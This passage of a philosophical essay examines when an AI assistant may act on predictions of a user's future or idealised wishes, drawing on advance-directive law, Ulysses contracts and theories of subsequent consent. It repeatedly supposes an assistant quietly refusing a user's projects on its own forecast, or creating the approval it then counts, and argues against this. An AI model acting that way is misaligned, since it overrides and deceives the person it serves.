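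One view gives priority to what a person would want if he had all the facts. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would not want to drink it if he knew what it was. But what a fully informed person wants for himself can be wrong for someone who lacks the information. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but your informed self already knows and has no wish to look. So several philosophers ask what the informed self would advise. In Peter Railton's version, this is what a person would want himself to want in his actual situation, if he had full and vivid information about himself and that situation and made no mistakes in reasoning.

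A comment under the essay describes how a machine might attempt this. It would build an accurate model of how a person makes decisions and separate the person's values from their beliefs. If it then replaced the beliefs with its own better ones and ran the model again, the man with the bleach would choose water.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to give a very powerful future AI a goal for all of humanity, described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", among other conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds self-knowledge and better self-control to the conditions. It would have the AI act on the resulting wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes would predictably agree.

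An assistant often doesn't need to simulate a better-informed version of a competent user, because it can give the user the information directly. If Lena thinks a long project will lead to a promotion, and the assistant knows that the company has cut the post, it can tell her. Her ideal self would matter more when telling her isn't enough, for instance because she can't take in all the facts or could learn them only by living through them. But those are also the cases where it is least clear what her ideal self would choose.

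The philosopher David Sobel calls one difficulty the problem of "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so there is an ideal version of Lena for each stage of her life. Given all the facts, last year's Lena may still value loyalty to her team, while next spring's Lena may value a fresh start. Choosing one version looks arbitrary, and combining them brings back the question of how much weight each should get.

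Paul's point about experience makes this worse. If Lena can judge a nurse's life only by living it, her ideal self must have lived it, and living it may leave her unable to judge her old life fairly. Sobel considers an ideal self who lives each possible life in turn, has her memory wiped after each one, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubts that she could then judge each life properly, or even that she would stay sane. He also worries that such a superior being might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

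Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply by proposing a kind of parliament, an idea they adapted from Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. Nobody has to live several lives, so the memory wipes are unnecessary. Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend the parliament only as a way to learn about a person's values, not as a definition of what is good for her.

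Using the parliament to break Lena's tie, though, still requires weighting her different selves, because the result depends on how many seats each one gets. The parliament will probably vote to stay if most members start from this winter's Lena, and to leave if most start from next spring's. The essay warns that members chosen at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

The ideal self is more useful where the different versions agree. Every informed Lena would presumably want to know that a project contract has a large penalty for leaving early. An assistant can safely tell her about it, but this is an easy case.

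### When the assistant creates the self it predicted

So far, Lena's future wish to leave has not depended on what the assistant does. Now suppose that she will want to leave only if it turns down her long projects all winter, and will otherwise go on feeling as she does now.

The assistant should not rely on the user being glad afterwards. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein once proposed judging nudges partly by whether people think themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant man to adopt a child. The man comes to love the child and is glad it happened. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that Thaler and Sunstein's test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way.

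Requiring approval both before and after would rule out the reluctant parent's case, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that too. These are his numbers, with the present self given three times the weight of the future self:

| | Parenthood, valued before | Parenthood, valued after adopting | Weighted total for parenthood | Weighted total for staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant parent who comes to love it | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
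| Eager parent who is disappointed | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

Beforehand, the eager parent prefers adopting, by 128 to 120. Afterwards he still prefers it, by 12 to 8, but adopting has sharply lowered the value he places on either life, and he would have been better off not adopting. Pettigrew's sum gives the correct result because each option's score is calculated from the values of the selves that would exist if he took it.

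The first row is troubling, however. Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge the reluctant man towards adoption, since the totals favour it, and they would do so if his future self had anything more than a thirtieth of the weight. Using sinister methods would make little difference to the totals. Even if the man's present self hated those methods so much that he valued the resulting life at 0, adoption would still score 32 against 12. If a method creates enough enthusiasm, that enthusiasm can therefore outweigh almost any objection to the method.

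At first, the same weighted sum favors leaving Lena's projects alone. If the assistant does that, her past, present and future selves value staying at 10, 6 and 6. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the total is 6.8. If it turns the projects down and she leaves, the values are 0, 4 and 10, and the total is 5.6. In the earlier table, leaving won with these weights because staying would have made future Lena miserable. Here, she becomes miserable only if the assistant causes it. An assistant that copied its forecast into the earlier table without asking what would cause the change would get the wrong answer.

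But leaving would win again if Lena valued it at more than 13 after the winter. Pettigrew could reply that a self deserves less weight the further its values are from present ones, an idea he uses elsewhere to stop an extreme future self from dominating. The discount would need to be steep, and someone would have to choose it. It seems better to bar an assistant from counting the enthusiasm it would create as a reason for creating it.

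The other views protect Lena less than one might hope. For Parfit and McMahan, weak ties would make a later self matter less, but one winter of short projects wouldn't weaken Lena's ties much. Still, if the assistant does nothing, no Lena will ever have an unmet wish to leave. Paul's case for choosing a new life in order to discover it doesn't support the assistant, because Lena hasn't chosen anything. Using the ideal self as a tie-breaker again depends on which Lena one starts with, since an informed version of present Lena would probably object to how the plan works, while an informed version of the new Lena might be grateful.

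An assistant can also hold a user to old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants whose picture of the user lags behind the user's values. At each step, the assistant's influence moves those values by α(M − V), where V is what the user values now, M is the assistant's picture, and α is the strength of the pull. If Lena now values her job at 6, her assistant still puts it at 10, and α is 0.1, the assistant pulls her back up by 0.4. The pull is an assumption of the model and was not measured in users. But an assistant that keeps suggesting projects Lena would have loved last year could plausibly delay a change she would otherwise have made.

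Leaving her projects alone isn't neutral either, since a year on a demanding project would change Lena too. But she would have accepted that project herself, and she could talk to her colleagues about it and complain when it went badly. If the assistant quietly turned it down, she wouldn't know she'd had a choice.

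## When may people bind their later selves?

Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, whereas Lena never asked hers to act against her present wishes. Patients give instructions like Alice's when they refuse a treatment in advance, as do people with bipolar disorder who ask doctors to ignore what they say during a manic episode. Courts and legislators have had to settle when such instructions take effect, who decides that they have, and how a person can revoke them.

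### Refusing treatment in advance in England

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an adult with capacity make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment in case she later loses capacity. She can use everyday language, and for most treatments she can tell someone her decision instead of writing it down. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. The lawyer Ruck Keene explains in *Advance Decisions* (2026) that she can't use an advance decision to demand a treatment.

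Once a person lacks capacity, a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment has the same force as a refusal made at the time of treatment. A hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after giving her artificial nutrition for 22 months against her advance decision.

The decision doesn't apply while she still has capacity to accept or refuse the treatment. It also fails if:

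- she withdrew it while she had capacity, which she can do without writing anything down
- she later gave someone a power of attorney covering the same treatment
- she has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision
- the treatment or the circumstances are not the ones she specified
- there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she didn't foresee would have changed her mind.

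An advance decision has no expiry date unless the person gives it one. Ruck Keene describes the case of a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. He had refused life support on a form downloaded from the internet, and a professional had filled in its "valid until" box without discussing the date with him. The court finished hearing the case the day before that date, and the judge found that the man had never meant to set a time limit.

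The rule about inconsistent conduct has caused the most argument, partly because people have tried to exclude it in writing. In the case of E, a woman with severe anorexia, the judge considered an instruction that contrary behaviour "should not be viewed as a change of decision" and would have held it invalid. Ruck Keene agrees that such a clause can't bind anyone, because the Act itself makes inconsistent conduct count.

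It is less obvious whether conduct should count after the person has lost capacity. In *Re PW*, an English judge had to decide this in a real version of Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness case (Poole, 2021). Mrs W, an 80-year-old Witness with Alzheimer's disease, had severe anaemia from a bleeding stomach tumour. With a transfusion and further treatment, she might live another five to ten years. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances", to remain in force until she revoked it in writing. When a geriatrician now asked whether she would accept blood to save her life, she said she would, "if it was clean blood". Thirty minutes later she refused it, and she still refused when he told her that she would die.

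Poole held that Mrs W lacked capacity, that her advance decision was no longer valid, and that a transfusion was in her best interests. He read the Act as covering both words and actions inconsistent with an advance decision, whether they came before or after the loss of capacity. According to the case summary *Re PW [2021] EWCOP 52*, Mrs W's inconsistent conduct included giving her children a power of attorney and asking for the removal of a do-not-resuscitate notice. The hospital trust and her children wanted this result, but the Official Solicitor, who represented her, did not support it.

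The evidence seems rather weak. Someone can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood, and the power of attorney did not mention transfusions. Poole himself warned that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency. In another case Ruck Keene cites, a judge thought a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have cancelled a valid refusal.

Still, the principle is more humane than Dworkin's, since he would let only a competent change of mind cancel a competent decision. English law gives some weight to what a patient says and does after losing capacity, without treating every remark as a new decision. But someone could use the rule about unforeseen circumstances to set aside any earlier refusal she now resists, by arguing that she never foresaw feeling differently. Ruck Keene thinks this comes dangerously close to replacing her autonomy with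 paternalism.

### A written request to die in the Netherlands

In a case described by Buijsen (2022) in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, Dutch courts had to decide how far an earlier request could justify ending a life. A woman whose mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia was determined to avoid the same end. Soon after her own diagnosis with Alzheimer's disease, she asked in writing to be given euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home. She later changed the timing to "when I consider the time right". At home she often said she wanted to die, "but not now".

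By the time she entered a nursing home, she could no longer make the decision. Her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out the written request. When the geriatrician asked the woman whether she wanted to die, she said several times that it wasn't bad enough yet. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and in April 2016, when the woman was 74, put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. Later she woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the lethal dose.

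A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules. It thought that the two versions of the request contradicted each other and that the doctor should have stopped when the woman had to be held down. Prosecutors brought the first criminal case under the country's 2002 euthanasia law, but the district court found that the doctor had acted with due care.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that decision. A doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia if advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will and the request specifically covers that situation. Every other legal requirement must be met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may look beyond the wording to work out what the patient meant, and may sedate her beforehand if she is likely to behave unpredictably. Her words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia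 if they show that her condition is not the one she described. But according to Buijsen, the court held that what she says after losing the ability to form a will doesn't automatically withdraw her request.

The court also set aside a disciplinary warning against the doctor, although its rulings had no legal effect on the parties (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020). DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that the review committees then gave doctors more room to interpret written requests.

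Mrs W and the Dutch woman both said things that conflicted with an earlier document. Mrs W's words helped to save her life, but the Dutch woman's didn't prevent her death. The district court reasonably argued that the written option would be pointless if doctors had to get fresh confirmation from a patient who could no longer give it. That argument doesn't explain why the doctor couldn't stop when the woman sat up. The movement may have been a reflex, but stopping to find out would only have caused a delay, and death was irreversible. Buijsen also criticises the court for never mentioning the right to life or the right to respect for private life.

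The earlier self's power is still limited under the ruling, because a doctor may always refuse and the patient must be suffering unbearably. Margo, happily painting, would not qualify, however well her request was drafted. Of 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia between 2012 and 2019, only 14 relied on a written directive.

### Asking doctors to overrule you

Advance decisions mostly deal with patients who can't say what they want. A self-binding directive is for someone who expects to refuse treatment later and wants doctors to treat her anyway. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and to ignore his pleas for release.

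The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes its requirements. The person must have capacity when she writes the directive, and someone must assess this at the time. She states when it should take effect, what care she wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the document stays valid, and whom to contact. One woman's directive said that if she developed manic symptoms or cut down her medication, staff should admit her and start named drugs at once. When the conditions in the directive are met, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment.

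She must meet the same conditions to revoke the directive as she did to make it, so shouting "I take it back" during a manic episode doesn't count. In Germany, by contrast, people can revoke a psychiatric advance directive without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because German directives can refuse treatment, even at great risk to the patient, and revoking a refusal merely allows her to accept care. This suggests that, in general, a directive should be harder to revoke when revoking it by mistake would do more damage.

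In practice, it is hard to judge when a self-binding directive should take effect. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch service users who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). One user's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", but she found it hard to say where normal excitement ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began. Another user's sister warned the clinic that the user was becoming ill. Staff had seen the user the day before and thought she was fine, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

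The courts can also be too slow. A three-country comparison with the same main title, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks. Van Melle and colleagues note that a person can fall seriously ill within days, and they suggest that a judge hear the person and rule within 24 hours. Few people in the Netherlands have written a directive, and those who agreed to an interview probably liked the idea more than most.

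In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the largest survey, a British one, using answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for others to respect a person's advance plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode.

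| View of self-binding | All respondents | Gave usable reasons | Most common theme in those reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 719 (77%) | 463 | Illness distorts their thinking (89%) |
| Neither | 120 (13%) | 37 | Practical problems (97%) |
| Bad idea | 90 (10%) | 65 | Practical problems (51%) |

These numbers are impressive, but only 5.6% of the charity mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Of the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding and explained why, 26 thought their views when unwell were still valid. The majority can't waive those 26 people's right to refuse, so a directive must be each person's own choice.

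Far fewer people write an advance decision than like the idea of one. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* reviews two British surveys of people with bipolar disorder. Only about 11% in the first and 17% in the second had made a formal advance request for treatment, and about 10% and 6% had made a formal refusal.

Trials support planning ahead, though not self-binding in particular. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports a randomised trial of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. Those whom peer workers helped to write a psychiatric advance directive had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the control group. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* cites a 25% reduction in such admissions from crisis planning compared with usual care. Britain's 2025 mental health reform includes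 offering people "advance choice documents", according to *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

But these documents record what people want, and they may work because staff and patients have talked properly beforehand. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of directives that tell doctors to overrule the patient. Some of van Melle and colleagues' interviewees thought a self-binding directive could prevent compulsory care by reminding people what they had decided and persuading them to accept treatment voluntarily. If so, part of the benefit comes from the reminder and doesn't require overruling the patient.

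### Competent people and temptation

Some self-binding directives are meant to take effect before the person loses capacity, because much of the harm has already happened by the time they lose it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people have also proposed such contracts for addiction, and that they usually take effect when the person is most likely still legally competent. This makes them similar to Alice's situation.

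The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of conflict as a game between a person's selves. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* retells it with a dieter who is one player when buying ice cream and another when eating it at midnight, because the two want different things. Richard Thaler's "planner-doer" model similarly separates the self that chooses from the self that bears the consequences. Both accounts explain why a reasonable person might want fewer options later. She can use a commitment device, such as hiding her cigarettes or paying into a Christmas Club, an account that makes it awkward to spend the money before December.

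Schrage says these devices "sort of" worked. Each dealt with one behaviour and left almost no record of what it had changed. He gives no figures, and the psychiatric trials don't provide any either, because they tested care plans for people with severe mental illness rather than devices like these.

The divided self is also a risky metaphor for an assistant to take literally. The metaphor explains why Alice might want protection at midnight, but it doesn't show that the Alice who plans is wiser or has more right to decide. Hidden cigarettes don't raise this problem because a smoker who wants one badly enough can look for them, whereas an assistant has to decide whether to obey Alice at midnight.

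Schrage wants assistants to make such conflicts visible. His proposal has three main parts:

1. **A charter.** The user writes standing instructions about what the assistant may do, what it should question and when it must ask. In his sample for a chief financial officer, the assistant may not "treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier commitments, but she keeps the right to reconsider and reverse them.
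2. **A log of conflicts.** Suppose her charter tells the assistant to flag any supplier contract that renews at an increase of more than 5%. At 11pm, she tells it to push one through anyway. It neither complies nor refuses, but records the conflict and shows it to her.
3. **Work held back.** For important decisions, the assistant finishes the task but keeps the result until she submits a revised request. She has to change an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, and rewording the old request isn't enough.

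Schrage thinks a charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to judge it by results. He doesn't claim that the earlier self is superior. His reason is better than calling one self the real one, and it also gives a user grounds to ignore a charter that she clicked through in a hurry.

Schrage hasn't tested whether charters improve anyone's decisions. He predicts that over the next decade, people who use assistants to avoid deliberating will diverge from people who examine their own conflicts. The measurements he suggests can be hard to interpret. If the financial officer changes one of 17 recommendations, she defers to the assistant 94% of the time, but he acknowledges that she might be exhausted or the assistant might be good.

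The second part also omits what happens when time runs out, which the charter would need to state. An assistant that "neither complies nor refuses" delays the renewal, which amounts to a refusal if the contract lapses at midnight. A tired person can easily get around the third part by inventing a changed assumption, while an honest one may only be able to say that she has changed her mind. Decisions about dinner surely don't need these rules, and Schrage accepts that most areas of life don't.

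### What Alice's assistant may do

Alice never asked her assistant to resist her if she cancelled her rule about unhealthy food, so if she cancels it, the assistant should order what she wants. A competent patient can withdraw an advance decision just as easily.

Suppose she had instead written this one Sunday afternoon: "If I ask for a takeaway after ten at night, say no. If I tell you to drop this rule, wait 20 minutes and then do as I say. Ask me on 1 March whether I still want it." The assistant could then justifiably refuse to order a late takeaway while the rule stands and for 20 minutes after she cancels it.

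She asked for exactly this, including the wait. A forecast that she would be grateful for it would not be enough. She and the assistant can also both check the trigger. If she had written "when I'm not thinking straight", the assistant would have to judge her state of mind, which even clinicians who know a patient find hard. She also chose the date for reviewing the rule herself, rather than relying on a company's default setting.

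The wait is still a small imposition on a competent adult, and Dworkin would not have made the competent Witness wait for blood. But that wait might have killed the Witness, while this one only delays Alice's burger. She can also phone the restaurant herself, and the assistant must not block her card or hide the number. If a disability makes the assistant her only practical way of getting food, it shouldn't refuse her at all.

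One could object that a 20-minute wait is too weak, since Ulysses would have died if his ropes had loosened after a set time. A person fighting an addiction might well want a longer wait, and for her the danger of giving in is much greater. But the Dutch system can make a directive hard to revoke because someone has checked the person's capacity, and using the directive requires going through a psychiatrist and a judge, whereas Alice's assistant has only her instruction and a way to measure time.

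The assistant also can't assume that the earlier Alice was the healthy one. In E's case, the judge would not uphold an advance decision without clear evidence that she had capacity when she made it. Suppose Alice wrote her rule while she was developing an eating disorder, and asking for a burger is a sign of recovery. An assistant that kept enforcing the rule would be reinforcing the disorder, and it couldn't tell this from the rule's wording. If Alice can cancel the rule, the mistake delays her by only 20 minutes.

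She shouldn't have to give a reason either. Her doctor may have changed the advice, her brother may be visiting, or she may have decided that she would rather enjoy her Fridays. The assistant could keep a log of her cancellations. If she has cancelled the rule on nine Fridays out of ten, it can show her the log at a calmer time, and she can decide whether to make the wait longer or give up the rule.

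## Can a predicted choice stand in for consent?

Unlike Alice, who wrote a rule about food, Lena has never told her assistant what to do about long projects. If it turns one down for her, it needs a justification that doesn't depend on an instruction. It might predict subsequent consent, meaning that she will approve when she finds out what it did. Or it might predict hypothetical consent, meaning that she would agree if it asked her, though she hasn't actually agreed.

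Either prediction could lead someone to say "she'd be fine with it", but they concern different versions of Lena. The approval would have to come from Lena next spring, when she will probably want to leave her job. Today she likes her job, and if the assistant asked her, she would probably tell it to accept the project.

### Approval after the fact

In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that later approval might justify some of what parents do to their children. For example, a father might make his daughter practise the piano, hoping that she will later approve. Rosemary Carter developed this suggestion into a theory of paternalism in 1977. (These are not the Dworkin and Carter who wrote about Margo.) Critics attacked the theory so heavily that Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, called it "dead in the water" before trying to revive it.

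Chwang relies throughout on a comparison with consent given beforehand, which everyone accepts can make an act permissible. If an objection to later consent applies equally to earlier consent, he argues, it can't be a reason to reject only the later kind. If he is right, doctors who do research on unconscious emergency patients, for example, could appeal to the patients' own later consent, not just to the patients' good.

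Critics usually assumed that subsequent consent meant gratitude. Donald VanDeVeer imagined a gang that knocks you out, so that you miss a flight that later explodes. You would be very glad, but the gang still wronged you, and you could demand compensation. Chwang agrees, and concludes that gratitude isn't consent. People can also consent to things they don't want, as when you agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant though you'd rather eat at your own. When a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards, Chwang had no desire for the citation but didn't mind it. For him, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, which takes more than having no opinion.

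The distinction helps in judging an assistant. Lena could be delighted in April that no long project ties her to her job and still be furious about how that happened.

Other critics thought the idea incoherent. Peter Gardner pointed out that people give permission for what is happening or will happen, not for what is over. VanDeVeer asked how giving up a right in April could change what others were allowed to do in January, and whether this needed causes that work backwards in time. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about not minding something afterwards, and that the same attitude gives prior consent its force.

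This answers only half of the objection. People can stop minding an act, but it may still have been wrong. If a neighbour borrows your ladder without asking and you later tell her that it's fine, you give up a complaint, which suggests that you had one. Chwang tentatively proposes that the ordinary word for subsequent consent might be "forgiveness", which would imply that there was a wrong to forgive.

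VanDeVeer also worried that subsequent consent might never come. Lightning could strike the person before she could approve, and it seems odd for the permissibility of an act to depend on chance. Chwang answers that we can judge an act by how things turn out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we go by how things turn out, prior consent is just as exposed to chance, because someone might trick a surgeon into thinking that a patient who refused an operation had agreed to it. If we go by reasonable expectations, the deceived surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had excellent grounds to expect approval before the lightning struck. He says the critics judge prior consent by reasonable expectations but subsequent consent by how things turn out.

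The reply is clever, but it undercuts Chwang's aim of replacing paternalism with people's actual consent. He accepts that if expectations are what count, consent itself confers no power, and only the justified expectation of consent makes an act permissible. On this version, he has replaced paternalism with a prediction. His two cases also differ in practice. The surgeon can ask the patient to confirm before operating, and the patient can stop the operation by saying no. In January nobody can check what Lena will say in April, and if she says no then, it won't stop anything.

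Chwang's most persuasive example comes from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and grabs him. Chwang thinks the man's later consent explains why this is permissible. Mill's simpler explanation is that the man doesn't want to fall in the river. His present wishes already favour stopping him, so the example gives little reason to think that later approval would be enough by itself.

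### Approval that the act produced

For an assistant, the most important objection to subsequent consent is that it would reward changing people's minds. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who does things to passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting. He replies that brainwashing would make prior consent worthless too. Consent counts only if it comes about in the right way, and brainwashing bypasses the person's reason.

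Chwang admits that some cases are harder. Parents in a cult restrict their children and teach them values that will later lead them to approve of the restrictions. But ordinary parents do the same when they insist on homework and raise a child to value education. The children may never have held an earlier opinion to respect. Chwang leaves it to others to work out which causes of approval are acceptable.

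The line he does draw would not protect Lena if the assistant's refusals made her want to leave. The refusals would have done so by making her job dull, and deciding to leave a dull job doesn't bypass her reason.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a similar case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that will change her beliefs. The psychiatrist says this is permissible because she'll be glad, and that she'll be glad because he treated her. Howard thinks this is a bad justification, but he doesn't think every value with an outside cause is suspect, since all our values have causes. If the patient can give independent reasons for her new values, her approval may count for something. However, even if Lena could give excellent reasons for leaving a dull job, they wouldn't justify making it dull.

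### Which change of mind counts?

A person who approves in April may regret it by August. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked how many such changes of mind a defender of subsequent consent would allow. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, and that their latest decision isn't always their best. For example, a patient might refuse while sober and agree a day later while drunk.

Drunkenness is an obvious reason to discount an opinion, but the people who change their minds in Dougherty's *Fickle consent* (2013) are competent. Alfred has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but on the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Bethany has let someone cut across her lawn, but withdraws her permission because she wrongly thinks he stole her garden gnome. He has proof of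 who really took it, so he knows that she will change her mind again. Dougherty thinks it would plainly be wrong to pierce the ear or cross the lawn.

Dougherty explains this by arguing that a rule giving priority to present refusals serves people best. It lets them stay flexible and reduces the risk that others will misjudge whether they consent. He doesn't claim that the present Alfred is the real one. If Alfred's friend acted on last week's request, Alfred would still be governing his own life through an earlier decision. The risk of misjudgment seems an especially strong objection to an assistant that works from forecasts, because even an expert forecaster is more likely to misjudge what Lena will say in April than what she is saying now.

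Chwang accepts that a present refusal sometimes wins. He considers a man who has sex with women who refuse, because he is sure they won't mind afterwards. Chwang first suggests that the man was arguably permitted to do this if the woman really doesn't mind later. That suggestion is a strong reason to doubt the theory. He then grants that the act is wrong and explains this by special rules for sex, where a refusal can outweigh consent given at other times. He contrasts this with a person who agrees to sell some Beatles albums for $50 and has second thoughts the next day. But the reason Alfred's friend should put the needle down doesn't depend on special rules about sex.

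John K. Davis, whose defence of precedent autonomy Vogelstein disputed, suggests a more general way to choose between preferences held at different times. The girl who hates practising the piano at eight and is glad at twenty that her father insisted has two conflicting preferences about practising. At twenty she also has a resolution preference, which is a preference about which of the two should have won. Davis argues that respecting her autonomy means following the resolution preference, even before she holds it. People tend to form this preference later if their competence is growing, which supports subsequent consent, and earlier if it is declining, as when a woman writes that doctors should follow her directive whatever she says once she has dementia.

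The proposal works best when the person is clearly more competent at one time than at the other, but Lena is equally competent in January and April. In January she might say, "Go by what I tell you now", and in April, "You should have seen this coming". Her resolution preferences would then conflict too, and she would need another preference to choose between them. If she held the same resolution preference in both months, the assistant would have a much firmer basis for its decision, but the obvious way to find out whether she does is to ask her.

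Even an explicit resolution preference doesn't settle every case. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves sailors sane but gives them a new goal, listening to the song, which they pursue calmly and rationally. Ulysses has again asked his crew to keep him tied up. Davis's proposal seems to favour doing so. Dougherty thinks the crew would be holding a sane man captive, but philosophers at a conference voted 27 to 10 in favour of the crew. That majority could rely on a clear instruction from Ulysses, whereas Lena has given none.

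### "You'll be glad I did it"

Perhaps an assistant could drop the word "consent" and argue that Lena will be glad. People often reason this way about themselves. Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with her own choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She reasons that if she works, she'll be glad tomorrow, so she should work.

A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She would love the child and be glad to have had it, but she should still wait. Harman thinks her later gladness would be reasonable, because once she loves a particular child, she can reasonably prefer the life that contains that child, even if her life would have gone better if she had waited. At fourteen she has no child to love, so the same preference isn't yet reasonable. Harman therefore rejects the principle that people should now prefer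 whatever they expect to prefer reasonably later, and rejects it even when they will be no worse informed by then and no worse at judging.

Future gladness can still be good evidence that a choice is the better one. Harman will be glad to have worked on the paper because that is the better choice. But the evidence is unreliable if the gladness would come from misleading information, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. By April, Lena may find it hard to imagine being someone who wanted to spend half a year on a project. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family. She would be more intensely glad to have had a fifth child than to have sensibly decided against one, but she still shouldn't have the child.

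Howard applies this to decisions people make for others, and takes an example from a story by A. J. Liebling. An old French clown fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs when he was a boy, to give him a funny walk. The father could have predicted his son's approval. Howard thinks the father's mistake was to consider only one option, and recommends predicting how the person would feel about each option, including doing nothing.

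| Decision | If they do it | If they don't | What the predictions support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman works on her paper | Glad | Regrets it | Working |
| The father breaks his son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has adapted to having few options | Glad, with good reason | Leaving the boy's legs alone |
| Parents choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Neither option |
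| Milo, a bored boy in a children's book, goes to school | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | Neither option |

Harman and Howard disagree about the implant because Harman thinks being deaf is worse than being able to hear and Howard doesn't. But both agree that the parents can't settle the matter by pointing out that they or their child will be glad about the decision.

Lena's assistant could argue that it passes Howard's test. If she is going to want to leave no matter what the assistant does, she may well be glad if it turns down the long projects and regret it if it doesn't. But Howard mostly discusses parents, partly to set aside the question of whether the decision-maker has any authority to decide. Parents have to make some decisions for a baby, whereas nobody has to decide for Lena whether she should take on a project.

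A person can also like a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent should never have gambled the fund.

### Ratification

Agency law recognizes a form of subsequent consent. It covers people, called agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals. When an agent does something without authority, the principal can ratify it afterwards. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the act then binds the principal as if the agent had had authority at the time. Later approval can therefore change the legal effect of an earlier act without backwards causation.

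Ratification has demanding conditions, though. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires the principal to consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of all the relevant events. According to Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes on past cases, a principal can ratify an act by implication, but she still has to know the material facts. She also can't split a transaction and keep only its benefits. If an assistant cancelled Lena's place on a course and got a refund, she couldn't ratify the refund and insist on keeping the place.

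A principal can also lose a claim by ratifying an act. In 1972 the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had ratified some forgeries could not claim damages for them from the man who had acted in her name. This is close to Chwang's account of consent as giving up a claim, and it explains why courts insist on knowledge, since a person shouldn't lose a claim she didn't know she had.

By the same standard, if Lena says "no problem" in April, her answer covers only what she knows about. The assistant would have to show her which projects it refused and when, and tell her that it refused them because of a forecast about her. A line in a weekly summary such as "managed 14 requests" wouldn't be enough.

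An assistant can't use ratification as permission to go ahead, for two reasons. First, an agent who expects the principal to ratify an act still has no authority when he performs it, and he takes the risk that she won't. Second, the doctrine protects principals largely because an unauthorised act doesn't normally bind them unless they ratify it. If an agent buys a van that nobody asked for, the principal can usually refuse to pay. Lena has no such protection. If she refuses in April to ratify the assistant's decision, she won't get the project back, because a colleague has been working on it since February.

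### What the person would have said

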